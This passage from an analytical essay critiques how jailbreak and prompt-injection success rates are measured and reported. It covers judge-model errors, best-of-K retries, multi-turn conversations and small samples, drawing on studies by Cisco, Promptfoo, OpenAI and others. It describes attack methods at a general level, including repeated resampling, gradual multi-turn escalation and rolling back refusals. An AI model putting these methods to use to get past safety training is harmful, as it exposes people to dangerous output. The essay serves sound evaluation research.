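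Judge errors can also change which attack looks best. In one of the paper's comparisons, the method that tried thousands of variants of each request had the highest reported rate. It dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that people confirmed. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed, so the result is a little too low. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

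### One judge for every model

A shared judge rarely makes the same mistakes on every model, because models differ in how they refuse, how much they write and how they hedge. In Eiras and colleagues' data, HarmBench's classifier would have given a rate of 51% for replies written as bullet points and 39% for the same replies written as stories, so two equally unsafe models that wrote in those styles would end up 12 points apart.

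An early example of a reversed ranking comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who tested 2024 models that Anthropic has long since replaced. In one version of their attack, with a single attempt at each of 50 requests, the success rate was 64% against Claude 3 Haiku and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when GPT-4 was the judge. With the phrase list as the judge, the rates were 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet. A buyer who wanted the more resistant model would have picked Sonnet based on GPT-4's judgments and Haiku based on the phrase list.

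The reversal shouldn't be given too much weight, because the gap under the phrase list was 20 requests against 12, which could be chance, and the two judges were much closer in many of the paper's other tests. For the strongest attacks on ten other models, the success rate was always 100% under GPT-4 and between 90% and 98% under the phrase list. The judges' results were close when nearly every attack succeeded but diverged at mid-range success rates, where most rankings are decided.

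Song and colleagues provide newer and much stronger evidence. They sent the same prewritten multi-turn attacks to five models and published the attack success rates under four judges. The judges included GPT-4o-mini, which worked from a written prompt, and two safety models, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Target | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-safeguard |
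|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 83% | 74% | 27% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 75% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75% | 68% | 80% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 59% | 63% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 55% | 70% | 59% |

The first two judges rank the DeepSeek and Qwen models as the easiest to attack, while the other two, both made by OpenAI, rank them as the hardest. Each rate is based on thousands of attacks, so chance can't explain the difference.

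Song and colleagues also had people label a sample of the replies. Their GPT judge's labels matched the human labels on 91% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies but on only 13% of those from DeepSeek's model. The paper gives these results as ratios, which fit a sample of 149 replies per model. If that size is right, people labeled 134 of the DeepSeek model's replies harmful, and the judge flagged 5 of them. For GPT-4.1-mini, people labeled 138 harmful, and the judge flagged 127 of them.

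So the two models were about equally easy to attack in the sample, and most of the gap between 27% and 80% was probably judge error. This is less certain because the paper names GPT-4o-mini as the judge for the main results but GPT-4.1-mini for the human check. Llama Guard came closer to the human labels on DeepSeek's model, agreeing on 77% of replies, but it wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones (9 of 15, by the same reconstruction).

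It is unclear why the GPT judge missed so much. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language models judge their own output more favourably, but that doesn't fit here, since the GPT judge gave its highest attack success rate to an OpenAI model. DeepSeek's model sometimes switched languages mid-reply or mixed disclaimers with harmful advice, and perhaps the judge mistook the disclaimers for refusals.

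How often judges agree also depends on the subject of the requests. On the DeepSeek model's replies, Qwen3Guard agreed with the GPT judge on 91% of cases about financial theft and economic crime, but on only 22% of those about unlicensed legal or governance advice. If a vendor includes more requests about such advice, its rate depends more on its choice of judge, whether or not those requests are harmful.

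### Specific rubrics and the vendor's own judge

Vendors know about these problems. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* repeats the example of systems A and B and proposes a more specific rubric as a remedy. Asking only whether a reply is harmful leaves the definition of harm to each judge model. Under Promptfoo's rubric, a reply fails if it gives step-by-step instructions for something illegal or includes specific tools, quantities or methods that could enable harm. Clear refusals and general educational information pass. Promptfoo writes that with criteria like these, "different judge models will converge on the same scores".

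This must be partly right, because a judge has no correct answer to reach without a definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point. A judge using a rubric that required specific instructions would probably also have rejected Claude 2.1's lists of placeholders.

But Promptfoo gives no data for the claim that judges converge. The studies by Eiras and colleagues and Song and colleagues can't settle it either, because neither gave the same judge both a vague rubric and a specific one. They mostly tested trained classifiers, which come with their own definitions of harm.

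The bigger weakness is that judges can agree on the wrong answer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on several kinds of request and were consistently wrong about them. When three judges misjudged a reply, the fourth was much less accurate than usual, and one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. Their mistakes were evidently related, so more judges or a majority vote would not have fixed them. In the MultiBreak test, OpenAI's two judges produced nearly the same ranking, which the human labels contradict.

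Promptfoo's example rubric also leaves out whether the instructions are correct, so a detailed, confident and completely false recipe would count as a success. That may be acceptable to a company worried about screenshots, but it is a poor measure of what a criminal could do with the reply.

A vendor could answer most of this by publishing its judge's true and false positive rates against human labels. Promptfoo includes these rates in its list of what to ask about an academic paper. It says in its post that it has tuned its own judges on millions of outputs, but it doesn't give their rates.

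When a company like Promptfoo builds both the judge and the attacks, its attack software usually keeps trying until its judge reports a success, and sometimes that success will be a false alarm, even if nobody intends it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear rise in the harm people saw in the replies as several attacks searched for better prompts.

The problem is worse when the vendor also sells a filter to block the attacks. Classifiers like ShieldGemma can serve both as judges in a test and as filters in a product. Suppose a vendor used ShieldGemma for both on the 100 replies in Eiras and colleagues' data. In the first test, it would flag 25 harmful replies and 5 harmless ones, giving a rate of 30%. The filter would then block those same 30 replies, so the second test would give 0%, but the other 25 harmful replies would still reach the user. The vendor could advertise a drop from 30%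 to zero when the real drop was from 50% to 25%.

A vendor can profit from its judge's errors. A judge that flags too much makes the untested product look dangerous, which helps sell tests. If the judge misses whatever the vendor's filter misses, the filter looks perfect. Vendors don't necessarily rig their judges, and a careful vendor would test its filter with a separate judge that people had checked.

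## How the number of attempts and the denominator change the rate

Suppose a vendor has a perfect judge and tests a model on 100 goals, with ten attempts at each. For 60 of the goals, every attempt fails. For another 30, one of the ten attempts succeeds, and for the last 10, all ten succeed. The vendor can truthfully publish any of three rates from these results.

| What the vendor counts | Calculation | Rate |
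|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | (30 × 1 + 10 × 10) / 1,000 | 13% |
| Goals reached at least once in ten attempts (best-of-10) | (30 + 10) / 100 | 40% |
| Goals reached every time | 10 / 100 | 10% |

Because each of the 100 goals got ten attempts, 13% is also the average success rate for a single attempt. An operator worried about a persistent attacker needs the 40% figure. The 10% figure is useful to an engineer, who can reproduce those failures reliably.

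These rates can also differ widely in practice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest in which Gray Swan collected its 272,000 attack attempts. Only 0.5% of the attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. But contestants reached 13 of 37 goals on Claude and all 37 on Gemini, less than a threefold difference.

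The contest also had two possible denominators, because contestants could see how an agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The successes make up 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, so every unsubmitted attack counts as a failure. Nearly all of those attacks probably did fail, since contestants competing for prize money had little reason to hold back a success.

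### Retries and averages

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1%, this comes to about 10% for 10 attempts, 39.5% for 50 and 98% for 392.

Cisco's 100% success rate against DeepSeek-R1 could occur even if each attempt had a low chance of success. If that chance were 5% for each of the 50 requests, making 84 attempts per request would give an even chance of succeeding at least once on all 50. Because the number of attempts is unknown, the 100% could come from a model that resists 19 out of 20 attempts or from one that resists none.

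The formula works for a single goal or a set of equally easy goals, but not for an average across goals of varying difficulty. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed on each of two models. On the first, every goal has a 1% chance per attempt, so 100 attempts at each goal would achieve 63% of the goals. On the second, attempts always succeed on one goal in 100 and never on the rest, so the best-of-100 rate is still 1%.

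The log of 1,000 attempts lies between these extremes. The next table shows the average share of goals an attacker would reach using attempts drawn at random from the log, alongside the share the formula gives for p = 13%.

| Attempts per goal | Share of goals reached in the log | Formula with p = 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 75% |

The formula overestimates the best-of-K rate because extra attempts make no difference for goals that always succeed or always fail. Applied to an average success rate, it gives the highest best-of-K rate possible with independent attempts. The lowest possible rate is the average itself. If a vendor reports only that 13% of attempts succeeded, its best-of-10 rate could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 75%.

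Estimating the per-attempt rate from a best-of-K rate is just as risky. Promptfoo suggests the formula 1 − (1 − rate)^(1/K), but warns that it assumes independent attempts with equal chances of success. For the log's best-of-K rate of 40%, the formula gives a per-attempt rate of 5%, while the actual rate is 13%.

A vendor that keeps its log doesn't need to estimate, at least for values of K up to the number of attempts it made. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated jailbreak attempts, relies on an exact result for this. If k of the M logged attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that K of them, drawn at random, include a success is

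1 − C(M − k, K) / C(M, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a goal with one success in ten, five draws have a 50% chance of including it. Averaging over all 100 goals gives the 25% in the table.

The paper adds that the attempts must differ, either because the attacker varies the prompt or because there is some randomness in the target or its defences. Sending an identical prompt ten times to a model at temperature 0 is close to making a single attempt, whatever K the vendor reports. As a check, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies per goal by the number of attempts. The median ratio in its own main tests was between 0.97 and 1.00. Cisco ran R1 at temperature 0, so nearly all the variety in its test must have come from the search algorithm.

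### Best of 392 against one

The comparison of 89% with 31% that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized came from a paper by Huang and colleagues, who developed a method called Generation Exploitation. It samples many replies under different settings of the target instead of searching for clever wording. Huang and colleagues took eight replies under each of 49 settings, for 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed that one. The rival method, GCG, used 500 steps to improve a string of characters added to the request, but the judge assessed only one reply to the final version.

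Both methods attacked the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat, but they did not get the same number of attempts. A request with even a 1% chance of success per reply would almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would try 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced along the way and count a request as successful if any of them worked.

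They also reran part of the experiment on 100 requests, with 49 replies per request under each setting. The one-shot rate stayed at around 20% under nearly every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, while many others succeeded less often. These changes cancelled out in the one-shot rate, but the best-of-49 rate rose because even a small chance of success adds up over 49 tries. This result partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' conclusion that some settings make a model more vulnerable.

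The backward formula can also be badly wrong on real data. Applied to an 89% success rate and 392 attempts, it gives a per-attempt rate of about 0.6%, but the rate measured in the rerun was around 20%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how far an attacker could get with retries alone. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests, without a jailbreak, only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a very high temperature of 2.0, they reached 83%.

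The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The 83% may also be too high, because the judge had 50 chances per request to mark a failure as a success, and replies at such a high temperature are often garbled. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless to answer. But similar problems probably affected the jailbreaks' rates, so a vendor or researcher who reports a best-of-50 rate for an attack should still compare it with 50 tries without the attack.

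Llama 2 dates from 2023, and retries alone may succeed much less often against newer models. The attacks that Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro probably raised the success rate, since the model had blocked every plain request.

### Forecasts from a small number of attempts

Retrying became an attack method of its own with the work of Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their software makes random changes to a prompt and resends it until something works (N is their name for K). They found that the success rate rose with N in a fairly regular way, which they described with the power law

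−log(rate) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. They used it to forecast success rates from a tenth of the attempts.

For example, suppose an attack achieves 20% of its goals in 10 attempts and 40% in 100. Using the natural logarithm, −log(rate) is 1.61 at 10 attempts and 0.92 at 100, which is 57% of the earlier value. If another tenfold increase reduces it by the same proportion, it falls to 0.52, so the forecast rate for 1,000 attempts is 59%.

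A vendor could use such a forecast to save money, or to advertise a frightening rate without making the attempts. The curve approaches 100% as N grows, so anyone who uses it assumes that every goal will eventually succeed. In the log of 1,000 attempts, 60 goals never succeeded. If those goals are impossible, the rate will stay at 40% however many more attempts are made. But ten failures in a row don't prove that a goal is impossible, because a goal with a 10% chance per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

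The regular curve is easier to understand as a mixture of easy and hard goals. Suppose the goals' chances of success per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The share not yet reached after K attempts is then 1/(K + 1), or one in 11 after ten attempts and one in 101 after a hundred. If every goal had a 50% chance, fewer than one in 1,000 would be left after ten attempts. Hard goals slow the curve, so a forecast depends mostly on how many goals have a very small chance of success, and a short test gives the least information about those goals.

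Researchers still disagree about the curve's shape. Halder and colleagues (2026) found that the power law changes to exponential growth when N is large enough. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law, and attributes the exponential part to the limited size of the test sets. It also describes a recent method that assumes the chances of success follow a beta distribution and extrapolates from 100 attempts to 1,000.

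That explanation makes sense, since any finite list has a hardest goal. Once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the remaining gap shrinks at that goal's exponential rate, or stops shrinking if the goal is impossible. The end of the curve may therefore depend on which hard goals happened to be on the list. Hughes and colleagues' data for GPT-4o bent slightly away from the fitted line, and they noted that a judge with fewer false positives would help to assess the fit at large N. A vendor that publishes a forecast should at least run some of its goals for the full number of attempts.

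### GPT-Red and the human attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to write prompt injections. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, "compared to 13% for humans". The scenarios came from an internal copy of Gray Swan's contest. The announcement doesn't include the number of tries either side had.

In the technical paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from scenarios with attacks written by people, removed each attack and had GPT-Red write a new one. GPT-Red had a tool for testing drafts on the target, so it could see the response, revise the attack and test it again before submitting a final version.

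The contestants could also rehearse, and they made about four attempts for every one they submitted. But unless OpenAI's copy of the contest differed a lot from the original, the 13% is probably the success rate of single human attacks, not the share of goals that contestants reached on GPT-5.1 with all their tries. Dziemian and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest such share of any model, at 35%, so the share for GPT-5.1 must have been at least that high. If the 13% is the rate for single attacks, OpenAI compared one saved attempt by a person with the end product of GPT-Red's search.

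Wallace and colleagues' other results help to separate the effect of the extra tries from the effect of the training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this task, did about as well as the humans when it could write only one attack without testing it. It did much better once it could query the target, so some of the 71-point gap does come from the budget. But GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries, which suggests that it really is a stronger attacker. A fair test against people would give each side the same number of queries per scenario on GPT-5.1 and count the scenarios that each solved. (A footnote in the paper concedes that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better, since people may find kinds of attack that it wouldn't consider.)

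The tool also made each query more useful. In another experiment, an attacker that revised its attack after each query had a higher success rate than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. An attacker who learns from failures raises p from one attempt to the next, so the formula with a fixed p no longer applies.

Further down the same page, OpenAI uses a different denominator when it says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a share of attempts, and the injections are in the user's own messages instead of in content that an agent reads. A reader who compared this rate with the 84% would infer a 1,700-fold improvement in the newer model. The paper has a closer comparison, a rate below 4% for GPT-5.6 in the contest's scenarios, but that is also an average over attempts.

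### How much could be chance

When a test uses few requests, chance can move the measured success rate far from the true one. Cisco's rates for R1 and o1-preview were each based on 50 requests. For R1's 50 successes out of 50, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the true rate that would produce a perfect score only 2.5% of the time. That rate is about 93%, since 0.93 to the 50th power is roughly 0.025, so the interval runs from about 93% to 100%. For o1-preview's 13 out of 50, it runs from about 16% to 40%.

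The gap between R1's 50 out of 50 and Llama's 48 could also be chance. The two models differed on only two requests. If they were equally easy to attack, either model would be equally likely to be the one that resisted each request, and the same model would resist both half the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference between true rates of 40% and 50%, a tester needs about 390 goals per model if each model gets its own set. HarmBench's full list of 400 would be just enough.

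Extra attempts at the same goals don't solve this problem. If a vendor treated all 1,000 attempts in the log as independent, it would report 13% with an interval of about 11% to 15%. But the log has ten attempts at each goal, and most of the variation is between goals, so an interval based on the 100 goals is wider, from about 7% to 19%.

Dziemian and colleagues' intervals have the same weakness. They report a 4.82% success rate for attacks on tool-using agents, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts, but the contest had only 18 tool-use scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Another set of scenarios could easily give a rate well outside that interval. The researchers warn against treating their absolute rates as measures of security in real use. They also found that attacks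 which had succeeded once often failed when they replayed them on the same model, and they would prefer to test each attack several times.

### Early stopping and missing runs

Most attack software stops working on a goal as soon as it succeeds. This saves money and leaves the best-of-K rate unchanged, but it can greatly reduce the share of attempts that succeed. With early stopping, the 60 failed goals in the log still use 600 attempts. The 30 goals with a single success use 5.5 attempts each on average, or 165 altogether. The 10 easy goals use one attempt each, so they contribute 10 successes instead of 100. That makes 40 successes in about 775 attempts, or 5%, compared with 13% when the software makes all ten attempts at every goal.

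Promptfoo therefore recommends that testers state K and report the median and 95th-percentile number of attempts per success, along with the cost. These figures usually cover only the goals that the attack reached. In the log, the median would be four attempts, which sounds alarming unless the vendor also mentions the 60 goals that the attack failed to reach in ten attempts.

Testers also have to decide whether to count attempts that went wrong because a request timed out, the provider blocked the account, or the attack broke the rules of the test. If the vendor of the log discards 200 of its 870 failures as technical errors, its per-attempt rate rises from 13% to 16%. Some of those exclusions may be fair, but a blocked account is arguably a successful defence. Readers can't assess the exclusions without knowing how many there were.

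Checking only the recorded successes for judging errors can only lower an attack success rate. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 withstood all the human attacks from the contest, after a person inspected the one recorded success and found that the judge was wrong. They disclose this, and the correction may well be right, but a tester who rechecks successes should also recheck a sample of the failures.

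A vendor can also distort the rate by leaving out entire runs. If the true rate is 40% and a vendor tests five separate sets of 100 goals but publishes only the highest result, it will report about 46% on average. Wallace and colleagues avoid this in one of their experiments by running each attacker three times and showing the average and the full range.

A similar bias arises when a vendor tries many attack templates and reports the best one. Suppose a vendor tests 20 templates on the same 50 goals, and each has a true success rate of 30%. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 42% by luck. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this rate from the one the chosen template achieves on new goals. They also found that researchers use "Top-1" both for the single best template and for any template that works on a given goal. In the log, if the ten attempts were ten different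 templates and the 30 occasional successes were spread evenly among them, the best template would reach 13% of goals and all ten together would reach 40%.

### Real attackers retry

Best-of-K rates are often the right ones to publish, since an attacker can try again and may need only one success. Promptfoo makes this argument and objects only to comparing rates measured with different numbers of attempts. A one-shot rate of 1% would understate the risk to an operator whose attackers can automate thousands of requests.

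K, the number of attempts, should reflect what attackers can actually do. Rate limits, account bans and monitoring all reduce the number of tries, and a test on a bare model usually includes none of them. The attacker also has to recognize a success. Someone who gets 392 different recipes for a dangerous substance, one of them correct, may not know which one to use. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the 392-reply experiment, the success rate was only modestly lower when a scoring model picked the reply than when the judge did. This suggests that automated selection can work, but the scorer and the judge had been trained in the same way, so they may have made the same mistakes.

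For some attacks, the share of attempts that succeed is more useful than the chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker who sends the same malicious email to 10,000 people with AI assistants gets one try at each. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 50 of those assistants would act on it, but the sender couldn't work out that number from a best-of-10,000 rate near 100%. Dziemian and colleagues also point out that low rates matter when agents process thousands of outside messages a day. Their contestants, however, could see the agent's conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

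Promptfoo's post also gives an example of testing the same product in two ways, first with plain requests and then with an attack that gets 25 attempts per goal. Promptfoo tells users to report both rates with the number of attempts (K) for each. This is better than most vendors' reporting, but the plain requests in the example get only one attempt each, so the difference between the two rates would include the effect of 24 extra attempts.

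## How single-turn and multi-turn testing change the rate

A conversation gives the attacker several tries at a goal, and each try can build on the last. Cisco has tested models with single messages (single-turn attacks) and with conversations (multi-turn attacks), and on most models the conversations succeeded far more often. Cisco argues that single-turn benchmarks therefore understate the risk. But some of the increase may come just from the extra tries.

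### What a conversation adds

A chat model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, because the software sends the earlier messages along with each new one. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write this as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}),

where q_t is the attacker's message at turn t, r_t is the reply from the target M, and H_{t−1} is everything that both sides wrote before. An attacker can spread a harmful goal over several messages that each look harmless. The early ones set up an innocent context, and the model's own replies become part of what it continues from. Many safety measures, as Zhang and colleagues point out, work best when a single message states the harmful intent openly.

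The attacker can also respond to a refusal, for example by giving a reason for the request or asking for a smaller part of it. Attack software can roll the conversation back, deleting the refusal from the history, and try a different message from the same point. If the conversation is going badly, the software can start a new one.

Multi-turn testing makes "one attempt" ambiguous. Suppose a vendor's software runs three ten-message conversations for each of 100 goals, and the judge assesses every reply. It finds one harmful reply in each of 45 conversations, which cover 30 of the goals.

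| What the vendor counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 45 / 3,000 | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 45 / 300 | 15% |
| Goals, with two restarts | 30 / 100 | 30% |

Long conversations, like repeated attempts, also give the judge more chances to report a false success. A judge that scores only the last reply avoids this problem, but it may miss harmful information that the model revealed over several replies.

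### Cisco's study of closed models

Conley and Chang report 30,090 single prompts, 6,986 multi-turn attacks and 1,456 conversations in their test of 15 closed models. The single-turn rate is the share of prompts that succeeded, and the multi-turn rate is the share of attacks, not conversations, that succeeded. There were about 466 multi-turn attacks per model.

Cisco made about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so it probably uses "conversation" to mean one goal, which its software attacked about five separate times. The number of conversations, about 97 per model, is also close to the 96 goals in Cisco's earlier study, which used five strategies for each goal. If that reading is right, the share of goals reached at least once could be much higher than the published rate. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, for example, failed 7.89% of attacks, so the attacks could have reached anywhere from about 8% to 38%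 of goals at least once.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
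| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Five Claude models (Anthropic) | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% | Up for all five |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, had multi-turn rates of about 12% and 13%.

A buyer would choose different models depending on which test they used. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn rate but the lowest multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 did about as well as the Claude models against single messages, but its multi-turn rate was the sixth-highest of the 15. GPT-5.4's single-turn rate was one-twelfth of Nova 2 Lite's, but its multi-turn rate was three times as high.

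Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but not these reversals. With 466 attacks, the random error on a rate near 13% is about three percentage points either way, and probably more, because several attacks shared each goal. Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5, at 11.16%, is therefore uncertain, and so is the order of the Claude models.

The success rate depended less on the conversation strategy than on the model. Cisco's software used five main strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation, whose average success rates ranged from 20% to 30%. With each strategy, the most vulnerable model's rate was at least 79 percentage points higher than the least vulnerable model's.

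Cisco also runs a public leaderboard that combines the two kinds of test into one score. According to Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, resistance to single messages and resistance to conversations each count for half. Using the rates in the study, GPT-5.4 would score 86% and Nova 2 Lite 79%. If conversations counted for more than about 65% of the score, Nova 2 Lite would score higher. The right weight depends on how attackers would reach the buyer's product, which a general leaderboard can't reflect.

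### Whether the two tests match

Cisco states on its blog that it tested every model with the same harness and prompt banks, which makes the models easier to compare within each test. The single-turn and multi-turn tests may still have used different requests, and Conley and Chang don't claim that the requests were the same.

The requests in the two tests probably differed a good deal. The single-turn test had 2,006 prompts per model, and the multi-turn test had roughly 97 goals. In the single-turn results, the subjects with the highest success rates were hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. The multi-turn results use other categories, including murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Many of the single-turn prompts also used a jailbreak technique, and Cisco's team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates.

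The Nova results are good evidence that the tests differed in more than length. An attacker in a conversation can open with the best single message and stop if it works, so with the same goals, judge and opening messages, conversations should succeed at least as often as single messages. Nova Lite's rate fell by 35 points from single messages to conversations, so Cisco's conversations must have used weaker openings, harder goals or a stricter judge. For instance, gradual escalation may work poorly against a model that would have complied with a well-known jailbreak straight away.

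The same differences must affect the other models too. GPT-5.4's ninefold increase may come partly from goals it was more willing to help with, or from a more lenient judge. Conley and Chang use the existing success labels in Cisco's data and treat the labels' reliability as outside the scope of their report.

Cisco's data therefore suggest that a model's score on the company's single-turn test is a poor guide to its score on the multi-turn test. This is useful to buyers whatever the cause, but the data don't show how the success rate would change if an attacker with the same goals got more turns.

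### The earlier study of open-weight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran a similar pair of tests on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
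| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

Cisco summarized this as an increase of "2x to 10x", but the ratios in its own table run from 1.7 to 8.5.

The method section gives more detail than the later report. For the single-turn test, the team drew 1,024 prompts at random from a proprietary database and sent each one once. For the multi-turn test, it tried five strategies on each of 96 goals. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, wrote the attacker's messages and judged whether they had worked. Chang and colleagues argue that this double role made the assessment objective. It made the procedure uniform, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could still have misjudged results consistently, and the paper gives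 no error rates for it.

They count 499 conversations "across all models", averaging five to ten turns. Running five strategies on 96 goals takes 480 conversations for a single model, so the 499 is probably per model. A "conversation" would then be one run of one strategy, which the 2026 report seems to call an attack, and the two studies' conversation counts would be in different units.

Chang and colleagues attribute the gaps to the developers' priorities. They suggest that Gemma's small gap may reflect stronger baseline safeguards, but its single-turn rate was above the 13% average. A model can have a small gap because it resists multi-turn attacks well or because it already does badly against single messages. Gemma was by far the smallest model whose size was given, with about 1 billion parameters to Llama's 70 billion. It may have been too weak to follow a long conversation and produce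 what the attacker wanted.

All eight open-weight models did worse in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones. Cisco says that this pattern "holds in closed ones", which is true of most of the closed models, but all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in multi-turn tests.

### The product behind the recommendation

Chang and colleagues recommend protecting open-weight models with guardrails and monitoring of a kind that Cisco sells. The report on closed models instead recommends changes to testing and reporting. But in its blog post about that report, Cisco argues that if no base model can withstand repeated pressure, companies need guardrails and monitoring outside the model. It also says the findings inform products such as its own AI Defense. Neither study tested whether such a product would have stopped the conversations. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, was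 more careful in an interview for Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, saying that guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

In the same interview, Chang said that single-turn benchmarks test models in "scenarios that attackers don't use". Cisco's own results are a reason to doubt this. Its single-message attacks succeeded against Nova Lite 64% of the time, compared with 29% for its multi-turn attacks. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email may also get only one message through.

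Still, Cisco prominently published the results for Amazon's Nova models, although they complicate its sales argument. A vendor that only wanted to frighten buyers could have left those models out or reported only the multi-turn rates.

### How much comes from the extra tries

If an attacker sent GPT-5.4 ten separate single messages for each goal, each with the 2.74% chance of success from Cisco's single-turn test, the attacker would reach about 24% of the goals, close to the multi-turn rate of 24.68%. This assumes that the tries are independent and the goals equally hard. Under the same assumptions, matching the multi-turn rate would take seven messages for Gemini 3 Pro and six for Claude Opus 4.5. If the conversations were about as long as in the earlier study, repeated attempts alone could account for all three increases.

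But these estimates are best cases for resending, because they assume that all goals are equally difficult, and real goals aren't. For some of the open-weight models, even the best case is below the multi-turn rate. Ten messages at Qwen3's single-turn rate would reach 74% of goals, compared with 86% in conversations. Either the context helped or the tests differed in some other way.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) kept more of the test the same by sending the same attack prompts both as single messages and spread over several turns. On average, 21.0% succeeded as single messages and 24.1% as conversations. The differences were larger on individual models. Of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. On GPT-3.5, no attack worked only as a conversation, while a third worked only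 as a single message. These models are long out of date, and the percentages for Claude could come from as few as 12 successful attacks. But the study suggests that spreading a fixed attack over several turns adds little on average, and that a tester who uses only one format will miss some successes.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, found a similarly small difference. Its trained attacker reached a peak success rate of 73.1% with single messages and 77.4% with up to three turns, although it was allowed more text in the single-message setting.

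Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that conversations succeeded more often than single messages when each got one attempt. They took the harmful goals behind their prewritten conversations and had an attack model write single messages for the same goals. Conversations also did better on the subjects where single messages had done worst, but some of that increase was to be expected, since a subject can rank low partly through bad luck. Conversations also had more chances to succeed, because a six-turn conversation gets six replies from the model and a single message gets one.

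Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with each other, but they measured how much the attack budget matters. They ran five published attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 messages to the target per goal, then with at most ten messages and no restarts. They also tested counting a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

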